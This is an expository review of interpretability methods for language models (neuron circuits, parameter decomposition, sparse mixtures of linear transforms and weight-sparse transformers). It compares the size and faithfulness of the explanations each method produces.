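Even a good replacement for the MLPs is of little use if explaining a single prompt takes thousands of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how many are needed on a standard grammar test, in which Llama 3.1 8B has to continue phrases like "The secretaries near the cars" with a plural verb. They kept the neurons that contributed most to the choice and set all others to their average activation. With about 200 neurons, the model's preference for the right verb was almost the same as in the full network. Circuits built from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the MLP outputs needed about as many latents, but the SAEs, one per layer with 32,768 latents each, add 8.6 billion parameters that the neuron circuits don't need.

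Earlier studies had found that neurons performed much worse than this. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference partly to those studies often treating the MLP's 4,096 outputs as its neurons, instead of the 14,336 activations in the middle. The nonlinear function acts on each middle activation separately, which encourages features to line up with individual activations. Circuits made of these activations are about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the outputs. The rest of the improvement comes from a better method for estimating each neuron's contribution.

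They also repeated a well-known example from Anthropic's work with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), in which a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They read automatically generated descriptions to pick out 23 of these neurons and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing any one group altered the model's answer, except for the group for states in general.

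Selecting those 23 neurons by hand is a weak point, since someone looking for a known answer among 257 descriptions is likely to find it. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The number of connections is a bigger problem, because recovering 80% of the model's preference on the grammar test took about 100,000 of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neuron graphs also have lower replacement scores than graphs from Gemma Scope 2 transcoders at 10 to 100 active units per token, although their scores match those of graphs from TopK transcoders.

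Labelling neurons takes much less work than labelling transcoder latents because there are fewer of them. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, or twice that many units when split by sign, compared with 4.2 million latents in a transcoder set with 131,072 per layer.

### Splitting the weights

Neurons belong to the MLPs, so neither they nor transcoders explain attention. Parameter decomposition covers both, because it divides the weights themselves into parts that have to add up to the original. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It writes all the parameters of a network as one long vector θ and looks for components P such that

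θ = P_1 + P_2 + ... + P_C

Each component should be simple, and each input should need as few components as possible. The paper defines a network's mechanisms as the components that minimize the description length of its behaviour per data point. Like the code for activations, this objective counts only the components in use on each input, not the space needed to store them all. Every component has as many parameters as the whole network, so a thousand components for GPT-2 small would have 124 billion parameters, a far higher ratio to the network's size than that of any published CLT.

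*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced how many numbers the method has to store by splitting each weight matrix separately into subcomponents, each the product of one column vector and one row vector. A subcomponent of a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns then needs only 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. The paper leaves open whether subcomponents learned independently can still add up to the shortest possible description.

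Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a successor of this method to a complete language model. Earlier work had covered only toy networks and single layers. The model has four layers, d = 768 and 67 million parameters, 28.3 million of them in the blocks. It is about half the size of GPT-2 small and appears to be the largest network that anyone has decomposed in full this way.

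For each token, a separate trained network estimates which subcomponents are necessary. The others should be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without affecting the prediction. During training, an adversary searches for the combination of removals that harms the prediction most. This is stricter than only testing the removal of every subcomponent judged unnecessary, because removing two subcomponents that cancel each other out could leave the prediction unchanged even if the network used both.

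The decomposition starts with 38,912 subcomponents for the 24 weight matrices. Each one has 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix, which gives these limits:

If all were in attention: 38,912 × 1,536 = 60 million

If all were in the MLPs: 38,912 × 3,840 = 149 million

The subcomponents have between 2.1 and 5.3 times as many parameters as the blocks. However, only 9,972 of them are ever used to a noticeable extent, and these have between 15 and 38 million parameters, or 0.5 to 1.4 times as many as the blocks. An exact count is possible for layer 1, where the 386 used attention subcomponents and 462 used MLP subcomponents have 2.4 million parameters in total, a third of the layer's 7.1 million. That layer's query matrix has 589,824 parameters, while its 15 used subcomponents have 23,040.

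These figures omit the network that estimates which subcomponents are needed, although it has to be run to apply the decomposition to new text. They also omit another 28.3 million numbers that correct for approximation error. The subcomponents only approximate the original matrices, so Bushnaq and colleagues add a matrix of differences for each original matrix to make the sum exact. Without these difference matrices, and with all subcomponents switched on, the loss rises only from 2.71 to 2.72.

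With only the necessary subcomponents switched on, an average of 205 per token, the loss is between 2.94 and 3.02. The original network reached that loss after 8 to 12% of its training. An adversary can do much more harm by choosing which subcomponents to remove. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging removals and 25 after 160 steps, so removing some combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents is harmful. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such removals would not be desirable.

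For comparison, the researchers replaced all four MLPs with single-layer transcoders or a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). At equal sparsity, the parameter decomposition had the lower loss, whether they counted active units or active parameters. But as with the pruned neurons, the training goals differed. The decomposition was trained on the network's predictions, while the transcoders were trained to reconstruct activations. When the researchers matched the goals, the decomposition no longer had the lower loss in every comparison, although its results depended less on the choice of goal.

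More important for the size question, the number of subcomponents in use stops growing even when more are available. The researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available, and each time about 6,500 to 7,000 were in use, counted by a slightly different criterion than before. Transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 latents used nearly all of them. The removal test explains the difference. If a mechanism were split into many overlapping pieces, with only one marked as necessary at a time, switching the others back on would make the output too large and spoil the prediction. Training therefore largely determines the number of parts, whereas researchers have to choose the size of a dictionary. It is unknown whether this also holds for a model a thousand times larger.

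### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Another way to need fewer units is to make each unit do more. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey and colleagues replace an MLP with a set of matrices, of which only a few are active on any token:

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) × U_t V_t x

The vector e_t and the threshold b_t determine how strongly transform t is active. An active transcoder latent adds a fixed vector to the output, but an active transform multiplies the input by U_t V_t, so its contribution depends on the input. In principle, one transform could handle many cases that would each need a separate transcoder latent.

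U_t has d rows and r columns, and V_t has r rows and d columns, where r is the transform's rank. Each transform therefore has 2dr + d parameters plus the threshold. The best results came from a mix with two transforms of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32 for every one of rank 512. These 31 transforms together have about 5,151d parameters, about the same number as 2,576 transcoder latents, so on average a transform has as many parameters as 83 latents.

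Lindsey and colleagues trained mixtures and transcoders with equal parameter counts on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The mixtures had much lower reconstruction error at the same L0. Even the smallest mixture did better than transcoders that took 1,024 times as much computation to train. Those transcoders had 32 times as many parameters, since the researchers doubled the parameters and the training steps together. The largest transcoders had about 10 million latents, so the smallest mixture was the size of a transcoder with about 310,000 latents and had roughly 3,800 transforms.

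These mixtures are smaller than transcoders but still large. A mixture of this size would match a gated MLP with 4d neurons only if d were about 52,000, almost ten times the value for Gemma 3 27B. Haiku's d is not public, but it is very unlikely to be that high.

Comparing at equal L0 also favors the mixtures, because an active transform of rank 512 uses as many parameters as 512 active latents. Counting active parameters instead, as Bushnaq and colleagues do in one of their tests, would reduce the mixtures' lead.

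In a test on the 18-layer research model, the mixtures also matched the original MLP's responses to small input changes more closely than transcoders did. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the Jacobian of a transcoder with L0 active latents has rank at most L0, a limit that doesn't apply to mixtures. This limit can't fully explain the difference, because pruned neurons are also subject to it and still did better than transcoders in Gemma 3.

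Transforms are harder to interpret than latents. The texts that activate a transform are about as easy to interpret as those that activate a latent (one transform, for example, is active on Spanish), but a transform has no fixed output direction to label. To describe what it does, a researcher needs SAEs before and after the layer to see which latents it turns into which others, so the parameters of those SAEs should be counted too. Some transforms had a clear function in attribution graphs, while others seemed only to repeat the latents they connected, such as a "France" transform between latents for France and Paris. The results are preliminary, and poor tuning could explain why the transcoders' curve flattens at large sizes.

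### Networks trained with few connections

All of these methods start from a trained network. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) instead trains new transformers on Python code with most weights exactly zero, so that each neuron has few connections to follow. For each of a set of simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could while preserving its ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those from dense networks with a comparable training loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the network was not doing the task some other way.

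Such a circuit is global, meaning that it describes the task in general, whereas an attribution graph describes a single prompt. It consists of individual neurons and attention channels rather than whole layers or heads (leogao, 2025).

The parameter count of a sparse network depends on whether one includes the zeros. Suppose one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and each weight's value takes 16 bits. Specifying a nonzero weight's position takes about 11 more bits, for a total of 27, whereas a dense network of the same shape needs 16,000 bits for every 1,000 weights. The file can therefore be very small even if the matrices are large. At a fixed total number of parameters, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. To match a dense network, a sparse one has to compensate in some other way, such as with larger matrices.

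A network can have small circuits without its individual weights being interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The tests covered a sparse model for code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense network. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, which greatly raises the share of explained parameters without explaining any computation.

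However, a sparse network explains only itself, so understanding an existing dense model requires a link between the two. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* proposes linear maps called bridges, trained to convert the activations of one network into those of the other at each layer. The training also requires good predictions from hybrids that take some layers from the sparse network and the rest from the dense one. Under the rules used for replacement models, the explanation consists of the sparse network and the bridges. A bridge between layers of widths d and d′ has d × d′ parameters in each direction and is not sparse, so if the sparse network is wide, the bridges could easily have more nonzero parameters than it does. Good predictions from the hybrids also show only that the two networks can exchange activations. The dense network may still compute the same result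 by different steps within a layer, much as a CLT can give the right output while skipping a step.
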